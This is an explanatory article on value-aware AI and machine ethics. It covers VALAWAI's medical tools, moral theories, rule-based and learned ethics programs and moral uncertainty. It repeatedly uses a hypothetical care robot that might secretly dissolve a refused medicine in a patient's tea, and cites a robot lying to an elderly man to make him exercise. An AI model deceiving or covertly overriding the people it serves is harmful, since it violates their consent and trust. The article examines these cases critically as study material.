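# Value-aware AI toolkits: building systems on theories of moral decision-making and testing whether they work

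## What value-aware AI is and which moral theories it uses

Value-aware artificial intelligence is software that represents human values explicitly, uses them when choosing or recommending actions, and can explain behaviour in terms of them. Researchers who build it borrow from moral philosophy and the psychology of moral judgement. The fullest attempt so far is VALAWAI, a European research project that receives about €3.9 million from the EU, according to the European Innovation Council.

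For example, VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols* describes a planned tool for doctors that would accompany the five-level scale of treatment intensity used at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. At level 1 of the scale, doctors try everything that might prolong life, and at level 5 they give comfort care only. The doctor would enter the actions under consideration, and the tool would report which values, such as patient autonomy, each action upholds or violates, and to what degree.

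In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2024) worked with three doctors from the hospital to break autonomy into three rules that a program can use to score it. The medical team must tell the patient the consequences of accepting or refusing a treatment, unless the patient prefers not to know; it must respect the patient's wishes; and nobody may coerce or persuade the patient either way. The team marks each rule 1 if it kept the rule and 0 if it did not, and the program multiplies each mark by a weight and adds up the results. With equal weights, the score would be two-thirds if the team informed the patient and followed their wishes but somebody pressured the patient. The program does not detect pressure, so a person has to notice it and enter the 0.

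### Values, norms and value systems

A value is an abstract standard, such as equality or autonomy, by which people judge actions or states of the world better or worse. A norm is a rule that requires, forbids or permits behaviour, and groups use norms to put their values into practice. Carles Sierra, a computer scientist in the VALAWAI project, gives the example of gender equality in *Máquinas que saben lo que importa* (2026) ("Machines that know what matters"). He treats this value as a preference for worlds in which women and men earn the same for the same work. The matching norm requires employers to pay the same wage for the same work.

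Not all researchers separate values from norms this way. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) describes values as principles of behaviour, such as speaking the truth, which sounds much like a norm. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), a study of robots that display value awareness, acknowledges that there is no unified definition of values.

A value system is a set of values together with their relative importance for a person or group. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a driver who cares about efficiency twice as much as sustainability. The short route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Scores nearer zero are better. With efficiency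 counted double, the city totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it does worse on the value that matters more to them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such sums depend on the units of measurement. If time were counted in units half as long, the totals would be −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the motorway, and a driver with the same priorities would take the city route.

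Figures like −1.8 are alignment scores, which measure how well an action or a set of norms serves a value. A score depends on value semantics, the measurable conditions under which an action or state counts as serving that value, and these conditions can change even when the value's name stays the same. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) defines autonomy as a person's capacity to understand their circumstances and decide for themselves. Under its labelling instructions, however, a choice promotes autonomy when it upholds or expands the patient's right to make informed decisions. A choice can respect the right while removing the capacity, as when a dying patient is heavily sedated at their own request.

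### Acting in line with a value and representing it

A system can behave in line with a value without having an accessible representation of it. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) compared the choices of 11 language models in cases where principles of medical ethics conflict. Justice ranked highest in every model, most often as equal shares for all, and the models consistently chose autonomy over beneficence (the patient's good) when the two clashed directly. *Values in the Wild* (2025) catalogued 3,307 distinct values in the replies of Anthropic's model Claude in real conversations. In both studies, the researchers inferred values by counting what the models chose or wrote. These counts do not show whether a model uses any definition of justice when it answers.

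Della Santina and colleagues compare a value-aware system to a firefighting crew that builds up a picture of the building, the people inside and the burning materials, acts on that picture, and can explain afterwards why it took the staircase. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, presents value awareness as a goal beyond value alignment, which means getting a system's behaviour to fit human values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) reports a stronger claim from the young field of value awareness engineering, that agents must be able to reason with and about values to behave well in real settings. The language models above are some evidence against this claim, since they show stable priorities although nobody has demonstrated that they reason this way.

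The better argument for representing values explicitly is that it helps a system explain its behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that a system that learns by imitating people cannot explain what it does in terms of the underlying principles. However, *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) notes that whoever writes values down as rules must foresee an exhaustive set of conditions and rank competing values in advance, and that utility functions (formulas that score outcomes) have to cover the same exceptions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also argues that a system can contain the content of human norms, as text or as formulas, and still fail to be aligned with them.

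### Awareness without consciousness

Sierra defines awareness in terms an engineer can check. A system is aware of X in a context C if it has access to a computational representation of X in that context. The representation must be coherent, sound and free of critical ambiguities, and the system must be able to express it in terms people understand, so that they can discuss the system's actions and ask for a justification.

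The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found usable rules for autonomy but no clear ones for justice, partly because judging whether one patient was treated fairly requires knowing how the hospital treated similar patients. By Sierra's test, a tool built on that work could be aware of autonomy but not of justice. Asking whether a system is value-aware is therefore useful only if the question specifies the value and the setting.

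Spanish commonly uses one word, *conciencia*, for both consciousness and awareness, but Sierra means only awareness. He defines consciousness as subjective experience, such as the redness of a rose or the feel of a pain, and awareness as access to a representation and the ability to process it. He also concludes that present AI systems have no experiences, no interests of their own and no moral standing, so switching one off raises no ethical problem. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and he grants that other criteria for moral standing, such as cognitive capacities or social relationships, would reopen the debate. The three conditions do not depend on this conclusion, so a reader who thinks machine consciousness is an open question can still accept them.

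Others use "awareness" more loosely. VALAWAI is one of eight projects that the European Innovation Council funded under a call named "Awareness Inside", and Della Santina and colleagues report that the projects define awareness very differently. One of them, ASTOUND, treats awareness and artificial consciousness as mostly interchangeable. Even VALAWAI's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a component that performs "the same function as human moral consciousness", though on Sierra's account the important word is "function".

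### Theories of what is right

A value-aware system needs particular values to represent, and moral philosophy is one source of them. The theories below disagree about what makes an action right, and a real case helps show where. *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) describes a frail 73-year-old with less than six months to live, whose assigned treatment level called for symptom control and palliative care. A doctor inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen to make the patient more comfortable, but the record lists the procedure as not useful.

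Consequentialism holds that the right action is the one that produces the best outcome. Here, that means weighing the comfort gained against the harm and cost of the procedure. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that consequentialism is by far the most common choice in value-aware systems. One likely reason is that outcomes are easier to quantify than duties.

Deontologists judge an action by whether it respects duties, and consider some acts wrong however much good they do. They would ask whether the patient agreed to the catheter, and whether anyone misled or pressured the patient. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues class autonomy as a duty-based value, but the weighted sum they suggest gives partial credit to a team that used pressure, while a strict deontologist would give none.

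Virtue ethicists start from character. They ask what an honest, compassionate and sensible doctor would do at a patient's bedside, and they distrust any formula meant to replace the doctor's judgment.

Under contractualism, an act is right if the person doing it could justify it to everyone it affects, or if all of them would agree to it. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if no one could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. Those affected include both the patient and the next patient waiting for the same staff.

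Principlism, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979, is the working theory of medical ethics. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of language models on clinical ethics, summarises its four principles: autonomy (respect the patient's right to make informed decisions, including refusal), non-maleficence (avoid unnecessary harm), beneficence (act in the patient's best interest) and justice (distribute care fairly). Principlism doesn't rank these principles or assign them weights in advance, so the clinician weighs them case by case. *Health Care Ethics*, a textbook chapter, notes that most ethicists rely on several principles at once. The doctors who recorded the catheter case judged that it promoted autonomy and beneficence and demoted non-maleficence and justice.

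### Theories of how people judge

Psychologists study what people actually value and how they reach moral judgments. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values proposes that people across cultures share ten motivating values, including self-direction, security, achievement and benevolence. He arranges them in a circle to show which are compatible and which conflict. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) bases its formal model of values on research from social psychology.

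Moral foundations theory traces moral judgement to a few intuitive concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Later versions add a sixth. A VALAWAI team working with Sony in Paris used the original five to position Twitter users based on what they wrote. Sierra reports that progressive profiles clustered around care and fairness, and conservative ones around authority and loyalty.

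Dual-process accounts distinguish fast, automatic judgement from slow deliberation. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who helped develop moral foundations theory, argues that quick intuitions drive most moral judgements. People often need to reason deliberately when the emotions behind those intuitions conflict.

None of these theories settles who is right in a moral disagreement. Sierra recounts an experiment in which psychopaths in a Lleida prison had to say whether they would kill a healthy but annoying person and use the organs to save five patients. About 65% said they would, whereas most of the general population refuses. A psychological theory can predict both answers and explain the difference by a lack of empathy and remorse, but it gives a designer no reason to build one answer into a machine rather than the other. Sierra concludes that a social consensus among those who use the technology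 and those it affects should decide, which is a claim about what ought to happen that psychology cannot establish.

### Why a toolkit must say which theory does which job

VALAWAI uses both kinds of theory. CORDIS describes the project's framework for moral decision-making as based on psychology, social cognition and social brain science, while the project's medical tool uses principlism. Using both is not a problem in itself. Designers can use psychology to predict which conflicts people will notice and which explanations they will follow, and then use a moral theory to decide what to recommend.

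Problems arise when researchers use a description of how people judge as a standard for what to do without saying so. The hospital work runs this risk. Its researchers planned to fit formulas to the answers of ten medical professionals, which would describe how those ten understand beneficence or autonomy. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, similarly propose an algorithm that learns clinicians' implicit definitions and then designs protocols from them. They write that the result will be value-aligned "by construction", but it will be aligned with what the clinicians said. That may be an excellent standard for treating patients, but it needs its own argument. A doctor looking at a low autonomy score should know whether it means that the treatment wrongs the patient or that colleagues at the hospital would say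 it does.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues state plainly that their model is consequentialist and admit that it may not match how people reason. They hypothesize that it can still reproduce the outcomes of human deliberation, but leave testing this in real-world settings to future work.

### Toolboxes, method kits and value-sensitive governance

The word "toolkit" can refer to software or to a method for designing systems. VALAWAI's toolkit is a set of software components that represent values and norms within a running system and connect them to its decisions. A method kit is for the people who design systems. In value-sensitive design, the best-known approach of this kind, engineers identify the relevant values and take account of them during design and testing, but the finished product need not represent any values itself.

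Sierra prefers to embed values in the software, because value-sensitive design requires engineers to redesign the system whenever the setting changes. The objection is fair, but it partly applies to a toolbox too, because somebody still has to find out what a value means in the new setting. At Hospital del Mar, several months of discussions with three doctors produced clear equations for only two of the four principles. Some work falls between the two approaches. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) turn values into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, then use software to check these for conflicts during the design stage. They tried the method on a network of medical body sensors.

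Both products can serve value-sensitive governance, which means choosing, enforcing and revising norms (rules for people or machines) according to their effect on stated values. Hospital del Mar, for example, has more than 1,600 healthcare protocols, each of which is a set of norms. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want their system to show the hospital's management how well a protocol serves each value, so that the relevant boards can decide when to change it. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) proposes scoring a norm by how it changes preferences over the steps from one state of the world to the next.

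Governing rules is harder than scoring single actions. The catheter in the earlier case fell outside the treatment level on the patient's file, and the doctors who recorded the case thought the patient belonged one level up. The catheter's alignment scores can't show whether the patient was misclassified or the rule itself needs changing. Another question is who gets to state the values. In *Responsible Technologies*, Osman and Sierra want people to decide among themselves on their needs and values and on how their technology should behave.

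### Fidelity, effect and justification

Sierra writes that several use cases have validated VALAWAI's framework and architecture. Validation can mean at least three things here, each of which needs its own evidence.

Fidelity is whether a system's computation matches the chosen theory or value definition. Mismatches can be small and easy to miss. For example, one of the three rules for autonomy in Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues is that the team must respect the patient's wishes. Their table of variables for the program records whether the patient understood the instructions, knew about the possible treatments and their consequences, and decided free of pressure, but no variable records whether the team did what the patient wanted. A program that used only this table would measure something close to informed consent and report it as autonomy. A careful comparison of the definition with the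 inputs is enough to find this gap, without a clinical trial.

A system has an effect if using it changes decisions or outcomes, compared with not using it. A faithful tool may have no effect if doctors glance at the scores and carry on as before. One of VALAWAI's objectives, according to CORDIS, is to show that value-aware AI can mitigate negative side effects, which requires comparing results with and without it. The 2025 protocol work left the effects on Hospital del Mar's actual protocols to later research. The European Innovation Council names validation in real-world settings as a focus for the project's final phase.

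Justification concerns whether the change is morally better, and by whose standard. Suppose the tool led doctors to refuse more catheters like the one above. If the recorded judgements are right, harm would fall and fairness would improve, but autonomy and beneficence would suffer. Counting the refusals would show that the tool had an effect, but not whether the effect was an improvement. That depends on how much weight each principle should get, and on whether the patient, the doctor or the hospital has the authority to decide. The tool's alignment scores cannot settle the question either, because they are already based on somebody's answer to it.

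## Turning a moral theory into a decision procedure

A moral theory can guide a machine only after someone turns it into a procedure that takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict on each available action. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have mainly done this by writing rules that forbid or require acts, by scoring outcomes and choosing the action with the highest expected score, or by having a program learn from cases that ethicists have judged. Contractualist procedures work differently, as do prompts that tell a language model to follow a theory. Most of the systems in this section date from 2006 to 2022 and are part of the field's history, but designers still face the same choices as their builders.

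An invented case shows how the methods differ. A care robot looks after an elderly woman at home, and she refuses a medicine. The robot can dissolve the tablet in her tea without telling her or accept her refusal. The medicine would help her (+10) with probability 0.6 and harm her (−4) with probability 0.4, while accepting the refusal is worth 2. Many of the numbers in the real systems are also made up.

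### Rules that forbid or require acts

A rule-based program takes a list of rules and facts about each action, checks each action against every rule, and labels it permitted, forbidden or required. The care robot might have a consent rule that forbids giving a medicine to a competent adult who has refused it. The program then needs only two facts, whether the woman is competent and whether she has refused. If both are true, it forbids the hidden tablet without weighing its possible benefit. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes informed refusal by a patient with full decision-making capacity as a legal right.

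*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) presents Genet (General Ethical Theory), a format for storing moral theories as data. Each principle in Genet has a short description of an act or outcome, a mark for good or bad, and a note of whom it applies to. The biblical ban on false witness, for example, becomes "lying", "bad" and "others". A separate setting for the whole theory records whether acts or consequences matter. Genet only stores the theory, so developers still have to write the program that reasons with it.

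Rules often fail by leaving cases out. A robot that silently dissolves a tablet in someone's tea has deceived that person without saying anything false, so a program may not count the act as lying. Genet's version of Christian divine command theory (the view that an act is right if God wills it) condenses the first four commandments into "blasphemy is wrong". It also drops the tenth, because it prohibits a desire rather than an act. The remaining commandments have little to do with medicine, unless the tablet kills the person.

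Rules can also conflict. Suppose a robot has a rule against giving medicine without consent, and its designers add a rule against letting a person come to serious harm. If a patient refuses medicine and going without it is dangerous, the first rule forbids giving it and the second forbids withholding it, so the robot has no permitted action. Rautenbach and Keet acknowledge that adding principles captures a person's views more exactly but also makes conflicts more frequent.

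An obvious fix is to add exceptions, such as respecting refusals unless a life is at stake. Rautenbach and Keet reject this, arguing that anyone who permits lying to save a life will soon be asked to permit it to prevent great harm, then embarrassment, then minor harm, until nothing is left of the principle. This overstates the danger, since laws have exceptions and still hold, and the word "competent" in the consent rule is already an exception. The practical problem is that the robot must establish another fact for each exception, and competence is much harder to establish than whether someone said no.

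Some rules look at an action's causes and intentions as well as its type. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present a software library that expresses ethical principles as logical formulas, and a robot called IMMANUEL that uses it. One of the principles is double effect, which accepts harm as a side effect of doing good but never as a means to it. The designer lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, what the agent intends, and a whole number for how good or bad each item is. HERA then permits an action only if it meets five conditions:

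- The action is not bad in itself.
- The agent intends no bad consequence.
- The agent intends at least one good consequence.
- No bad consequence serves as a means to a good one.
- The good outweighs the bad overall.

In one of their examples, an elder-care robot falsely tells Mr Smith that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie works, and he becomes healthier. Lindner and colleagues score his false belief at −1 and his health at +5. Because the false belief is what gets him to exercise, the lie fails the fourth condition. The hidden tablet would fail it too if the designer gave the woman's false belief a negative score, since she drinks the tea only because she thinks it is just tea. If the designer entered 0, the program would find no bad means and the tablet would pass that condition, so even this rule depends on the designer's choice of numbers.

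The logic can also produce verdicts that the theory's defenders may not recognise. In another example, a boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three people by throwing the biggest person overboard. HERA's version of double effect permits this because it treats an action as the cause of a death only if the person would otherwise have lived, and here the victim would have drowned anyway. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge more elaborate definitions of causation but consider them irrelevant for their purposes. The definition affects how faithfully HERA represents the theory, though, because someone who believes in double effect could accept all five conditions and still think that throwing a person into the sea helps cause that person's death.

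### Expected value over outcomes

A consequence-based program takes the possible outcomes of each action, along with each outcome's probability and utility (a number for how good or bad the outcome is). It multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and recommends the action with the highest total. Hiding the tablet scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−4) = 4.4 and accepting the refusal scores 2, so the program recommends hiding the tablet, which the consent rule forbids. The sum does not include her refusal, so more careful arithmetic would not remove the disagreement.

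*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, an early program that implements Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each action and each person affected, the user chooses one of five levels of pleasure, which the program converts to a number from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable). The user also chooses a likelihood, which becomes 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for everyone affected, and presents the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie. Anderson and colleagues argue that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, because it can do the sums strictly, treat people impartially and consider every option.

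Finding the numbers is harder than doing the sums, and small changes to the numbers can reverse the answer. If the possible harm from the medicine were −10 instead of −4, the two options would tie at 2. If the chance of benefit fell below about 43%, accepting the refusal would score higher. Missing numbers are more dangerous than wrong ones because the output doesn't show that anything was left out. Suppose the designers forgot that the woman might find out about the tablet and stop trusting the robot, which would lower the tablet's total by 3 points on average. The true total would be 1.4, but the program would still report 4.4.

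Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn what is good by watching people. In their deliberately silly example, a robot does not know whether baking a cake is good or whether killing three people is good. It starts with four hypotheses (both are good, both are bad, only the cake is good, or only the deaths are good) and gives each a probability of 25%. It assumes that people are four times as likely to praise something if it is good as if it is bad, and four times as likely to condemn something if it is bad as if it is good. After it sees one person praise a cake and another condemn a killing, it puts 64% on the hypothesis that cakes are good and deaths are bad. It is then 80% confident that utilitarianism permits baking the cake. This spares designers some of the guesswork, although they still have to invent the likelihoods. The robot also learns only what people approve of,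 so if relatives praised every tablet that was swallowed, including hidden ones, it would come to value hidden tablets.

Anderson and colleagues abandoned Jeremy's theory as a complete guide because most ethicists think it can violate individual rights, even with accurate utilities. For instance, it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

### Principles learned from judged cases

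Anderson and colleagues turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed seven duties: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Each duty is *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues objected that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing, so they looked for a way to learn how to rank the duties from cases on which ethicists already agree.

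Their first program, MedEthEx, covers almost the same situation as the care-robot case. A competent adult refuses a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both options on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, mostly on a scale from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction), and names the better option. In one training case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting the refusal scores badly on avoiding harm, since the patient will probably die, but it scores highest on autonomy, and the ethicist judges it correct. The scales allow 18 cases, and MedEthEx needed only four of them to learn a principle that covered the rest.

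*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other kinds of dilemma. It also takes scored pairs of actions and an ethicist's verdict on each pair. It then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for general logical rules that fit a set of examples, to produce a rule for telling which of two actions is ethically preferable.

An example about assisted driving shows how GenEth searches for a rule. A driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object in the road, and the question is whether the car should take control. Leaving the driver alone scores +1 on respect for the driver's autonomy and taking control scores −1, while the other scores are equal. The ethicist prefers leaving the driver alone, so the better action leads by 2 points on autonomy. GenEth also stores the reverse comparison, −2, as an example that the rule must reject. It starts with a rule that accepts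 every comparison, then raises the minimum difference in autonomy until the rule rejects the reverse comparison. At this point, an action counts as preferable if it is no more than 1 point worse on autonomy than the alternative.

Next, the ethicist enters a case in which a driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist wants the car to take control, which is 2 points better on lane-keeping and 2 points worse on autonomy. The search finds no single set of minimums that fits both cases, so GenEth adds an alternative. An action is now preferable if it is at least 1 point better on lane-keeping, or if it is no more than 1 point worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy. After six cases, the rule has five such alternatives.

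A learned rule has two advantages over a weighted sum. Each part of the rule comes from particular cases, which the system can cite as precedents for what it does. The rule also needs no fixed exchange rate between duties. Under a weighted sum, a big enough gain in health always outweighs a loss of autonomy, whereas a learned rule can forbid that trade however large the gain. Anderson and Anderson report having proved earlier that simple weights cannot capture the relationships between the duties.

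Learned rules tend to fail on cases unlike those they came from. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child, and the automatic control would steer back into it. Under the rule GenEth learned from six cases, being better for either lane-keeping or preventing harm is enough to make an action preferable. Taking control is better for lane-keeping and leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything and that more would refine the rule, but a car on the road may encounter a missing case before ethicists have considered it.

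They tested GenEth's rules by putting dilemmas from four domains to five ethicists. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and a majority never disagreed with it on any question. This somewhat overstates the program's performance, because about 60% of the questions were cases it had trained on, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with it every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 of 112, or 85%. The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, which is the decision the care robot has to make.

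Learned principles would need three additions to settle that problem. First, they would need training cases that include secret dosing. MedEthEx has no score of −2 for autonomy because its dilemma never involves forcing treatment on anyone, so none of its 18 cases resembles the tea. Second, they would need information about the kind of refusal. Anderson and colleagues call a decision fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and its consequences, is free from outside pressure, and is not acting under the influence of pain, medication or irrational fear. Third, they would need a separate component to handle the odds of 0.6 and 0.4, since Anderson and Anderson leave probability to other parts of the system.

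Ethicists would also have to agree on the answers. They might accept a clear-headed patient's refusal of a mildly helpful medicine and approve of secretly medicating a delirious patient who would otherwise die. A program could learn both verdicts perfectly. The woman in the example may be lucid but frightened of side effects, which would put her case between these two. The program would then decide it according to where its search happened to set the minimums.

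Meier and colleagues took a different approach with METHAD, an adviser on clinical ethics. They argue that true-or-false rules work poorly for cases that are not clear-cut, and that covering every relevant factor would produce a long list of convoluted rules. Their system is a network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. Some nodes represent facts about the case, such as whether the patient has the capacity to decide, and others represent beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. The team left justice out of this pilot version. Each node adds up its weighted inputs, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and passes it on, and this repeats until the values stop changing. The output runs from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). The program finds the weights by trial and error, keeping and recombining the sets that come closest to the given solutions for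 its training cases. METHAD's output can indicate doubt in a way that GenEth's cannot, but a score of 0.55 is harder to explain to a patient than a rule with a precedent.

Newer work still draws on human judgement but has moved away from ethicists' verdicts. In their clinical protocol project, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) propose to learn what doctors mean by each principle, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) learn people's priorities from their preferences and behaviour. Cases are easier to collect this way because researchers no longer have to wait for ethicists to agree, but that agreement was Anderson and Anderson's main reason for trusting the answers.

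### Who picks the theory

Anderson and Anderson would leave the choice to a consensus of ethicists, and they think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. Rautenbach and Keet would leave it to the user. Genet comes with four base theories: utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism (the duty-based ethics of Immanuel Kant) and Christian divine command theory. The user picks one and adjusts it within limits. For example, a utilitarian can delete the need for love from the list of things worth maximising. Users can also set how much weight to give requests from people who are drunk, medicated or grieving.

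The choice of user can matter as much as the choice of theory. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a smart home that detects domestic violence. It may call the police if it acts on behalf of the family, but may protect the abusive husband by not calling if it acts on his behalf. Letting the patient choose the theory doesn't guarantee that the machine will respect her wishes either. If the woman in the care-robot case had picked utilitarianism when she set up the robot, it could drug her tea. Genet does not let anyone change a theory while the machine is running, so she could not switch to Kantianism when she saw the tablet.

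Most people also cannot name the moral theory they hold. *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents* (Seakgwa, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, presents three tools for identifying it. In the first, users rate how far they agree with 34 statements from psychological questionnaires. In the second, they respond to 31 short scenarios about values such as care, loyalty and authority. In the third, they read thought experiments and say which principle they would apply to each. Each tool then assigns the user one of Genet's four theories.

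Twenty people completed the study, 17 of them computer science students and three from a mailing list for philosophers. They found all three tools easy enough to use, with average scores of 79.2, 71.4 and 73.1 on a standard usability scale where anything above 68 counts as acceptable. To check accuracy, Seakgwa compared each tool's results with how far the users agreed with plain statements of the theories and with how they judged new dilemmas. Few of the results matched to a statistically significant degree, and he concluded that the tools were equally inaccurate. One participant whom the questionnaire tool labelled a utilitarian agreed completely with the statement of utilitarianism, but scored 90% for divine command theory and 56% for utilitarianism on the new dilemmas.

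The study is too small to show that the tools do not work. Only three people used the questionnaire tool, nine used the scenarios and eight used the thought experiments. Seakgwa calculates that groups this small could not reliably reveal a correlation weaker than 0.9, and psychologists usually find far weaker ones. The two moral philosophers in the study both received the label closest to how they described their own views, although one combined utilitarianism, virtue ethics and the ethics of care, a combination that is not among Genet's options.

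The better evidence against such tools comes from a study, cited by Seakgwa, in which the developers of one of the questionnaires tested 960 participants. They found only low correlations between people's scores and their other moral judgements, and concluded that ordinary people have no single theory behind what they judge and do. If so, a better questionnaire would not help much, because most users would have no single theory for it to measure. Seakgwa suggests that matching a machine to a user's partial leanings might still be better than using the same theory for everyone, but the Cape Town study did not test this.

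Lindner and colleagues run several moral principles side by side so that they don't have to choose one. For Mr Smith's robot, utilitarianism permits only the lie, while double effect forbids it. HERA's Pareto principle rules out an action only if some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so it permits both lying and not lying. Lindner and colleagues expect more people to accept an action when the principles agree on it. If the principles disagree, the robot can pause and ask a human what to do.

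### Acting under moral uncertainty

Sometimes a machine has to act while its designers are still unsure which moral theory is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about whether the medicine will work and from the uncertainty in the cake example, where the robot did not know which outcomes were good. Suppose the care robot's designers are 40% confident in consequentialism, 35% confident in a duty-based view centred on consent, and 25% confident in virtue ethics, according to which an honest carer would not trick a patient.

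The simplest method is to follow the theory the designers are most confident in. Here that is consequentialism, so the robot hides the tablet, even though the designers are 60% confident in theories that condemn this. The method also depends on how they count theories. If they split consequentialism into two versions, one about happiness and one about satisfying preferences, and give each 20%, the consent view becomes the theory they are most confident in. The robot then accepts the refusal, although both versions may still recommend hiding the tablet and the designers' total confidence in consequentialism has not changed.

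With weighted voting, each theory gets votes in proportion to the designers' confidence in it. Accepting the refusal beats the hidden tablet by 60 to 40. The result becomes less stable once the robot has a third option, such as trying to persuade the woman, which is what MedEthEx considered. The theories might then rank the options like this:

| Theory and confidence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
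| Consequentialism, 40% | Hide the tablet | Persuade | Accept the refusal |
| Consent-based duty, 35% | Accept the refusal | Persuade | Hide the tablet |
| Virtue ethics, 25% | Persuade | Accept the refusal | Hide the tablet |

If only first choices count, the hidden tablet now wins with 40% of the vote, because the other 60% is split between the other two options. If each theory's best option instead gets two points and its middle option gets one, persuasion wins with 1.25 points, against 0.95 for accepting the refusal and 0.80 for the tablet. Someone therefore has to choose a voting rule, and the moral theories do not supply one. Voting also ignores how much is at stake, so a theory on which an option is slightly better than the others has the same influence as an equally credible theory on which that option is monstrous.

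Maximising expected choiceworthiness is meant to fix this. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an action. The method multiplies each theory's score for an action by the designers' confidence in the theory, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total, as an expected-value calculation does with outcomes. Of the original two options, consequentialism favours the hidden tablet by 2.4 points (4.4 minus 2). At 40% confidence, this contributes 0.96 points in the tablet's favour.

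The calculation also requires a score for how bad the deception is according to the consent view and virtue ethics. If both put it at 1 point, they contribute 0.6 against hiding the tablet, and the robot hides it. At 2 points, they contribute 1.2, and the robot accepts the refusal. The answer changes at 1.6 points, but it is unclear what would make 1.6 the right or wrong figure. Consequentialism measures health and comfort, but a consent rule may only separate permitted acts from forbidden ones, without specifying how many units of comfort a violation is worth. Some deontologists would say that no amount of benefit could justify the deception, which amounts to an infinite penalty. Even 1% confidence in their view would then outweigh the other 99%.

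One response is to put every theory on the same scale, for instance by scoring its best available option 1 and its worst 0. With only two options, this is equivalent to weighted voting, so accepting the refusal wins by 0.6 to 0.4 and the size of the stakes is again ignored. If the medicine's possible benefit were +1,000 instead of +10, the gap between the two options under consequentialism would be far larger, but after rescaling it would still be 1. Comparing stakes across theories requires a common unit, and to choose one, the designers must judge how much consent is worth in terms of health.

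For the care robot, asking a human may therefore be more useful than any of these formulas. If the tablet can wait, the robot can leave it on the table and call a nurse, who can find out why the woman refused. This only works when there is time and someone competent to ask. The designers also have to choose in advance what the robot does by default when nobody answers at night.

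## Building agents that decide by what they can justify to others

The care robot in the previous section could hide a tablet in a woman's tea or accept her refusal. A contractualist would ask whether anyone could justify the hidden tablet to her. If she understands what she is refusing, nobody could, and the robot can reach this answer without estimating how much good the medicine would do.

Researchers turn to contractualism because they see gaps in both of the usual methods. Vidal, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) object in *Moral agents as relational systems* that utilitarian algorithms are insensitive to how benefits and burdens are distributed, as long as the majority benefits. Suppose a cleaning robot that runs at night saves nine residents 2 points of trouble each but causes the tenth, a light sleeper, 12 points of trouble. The net benefit is 6 points, so a utilitarian program runs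 the robot every night, although the tenth resident gets nothing in return.

Fixed rules don't allow for exceptions that everyone would accept. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary company where staff must send their supervisor a report by 5pm on Friday. An employee who spent all Friday helping that supervisor with an emergency could probably send it late, because the supervisor would agree if asked.

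### Ideal agreement and its cheaper substitutes

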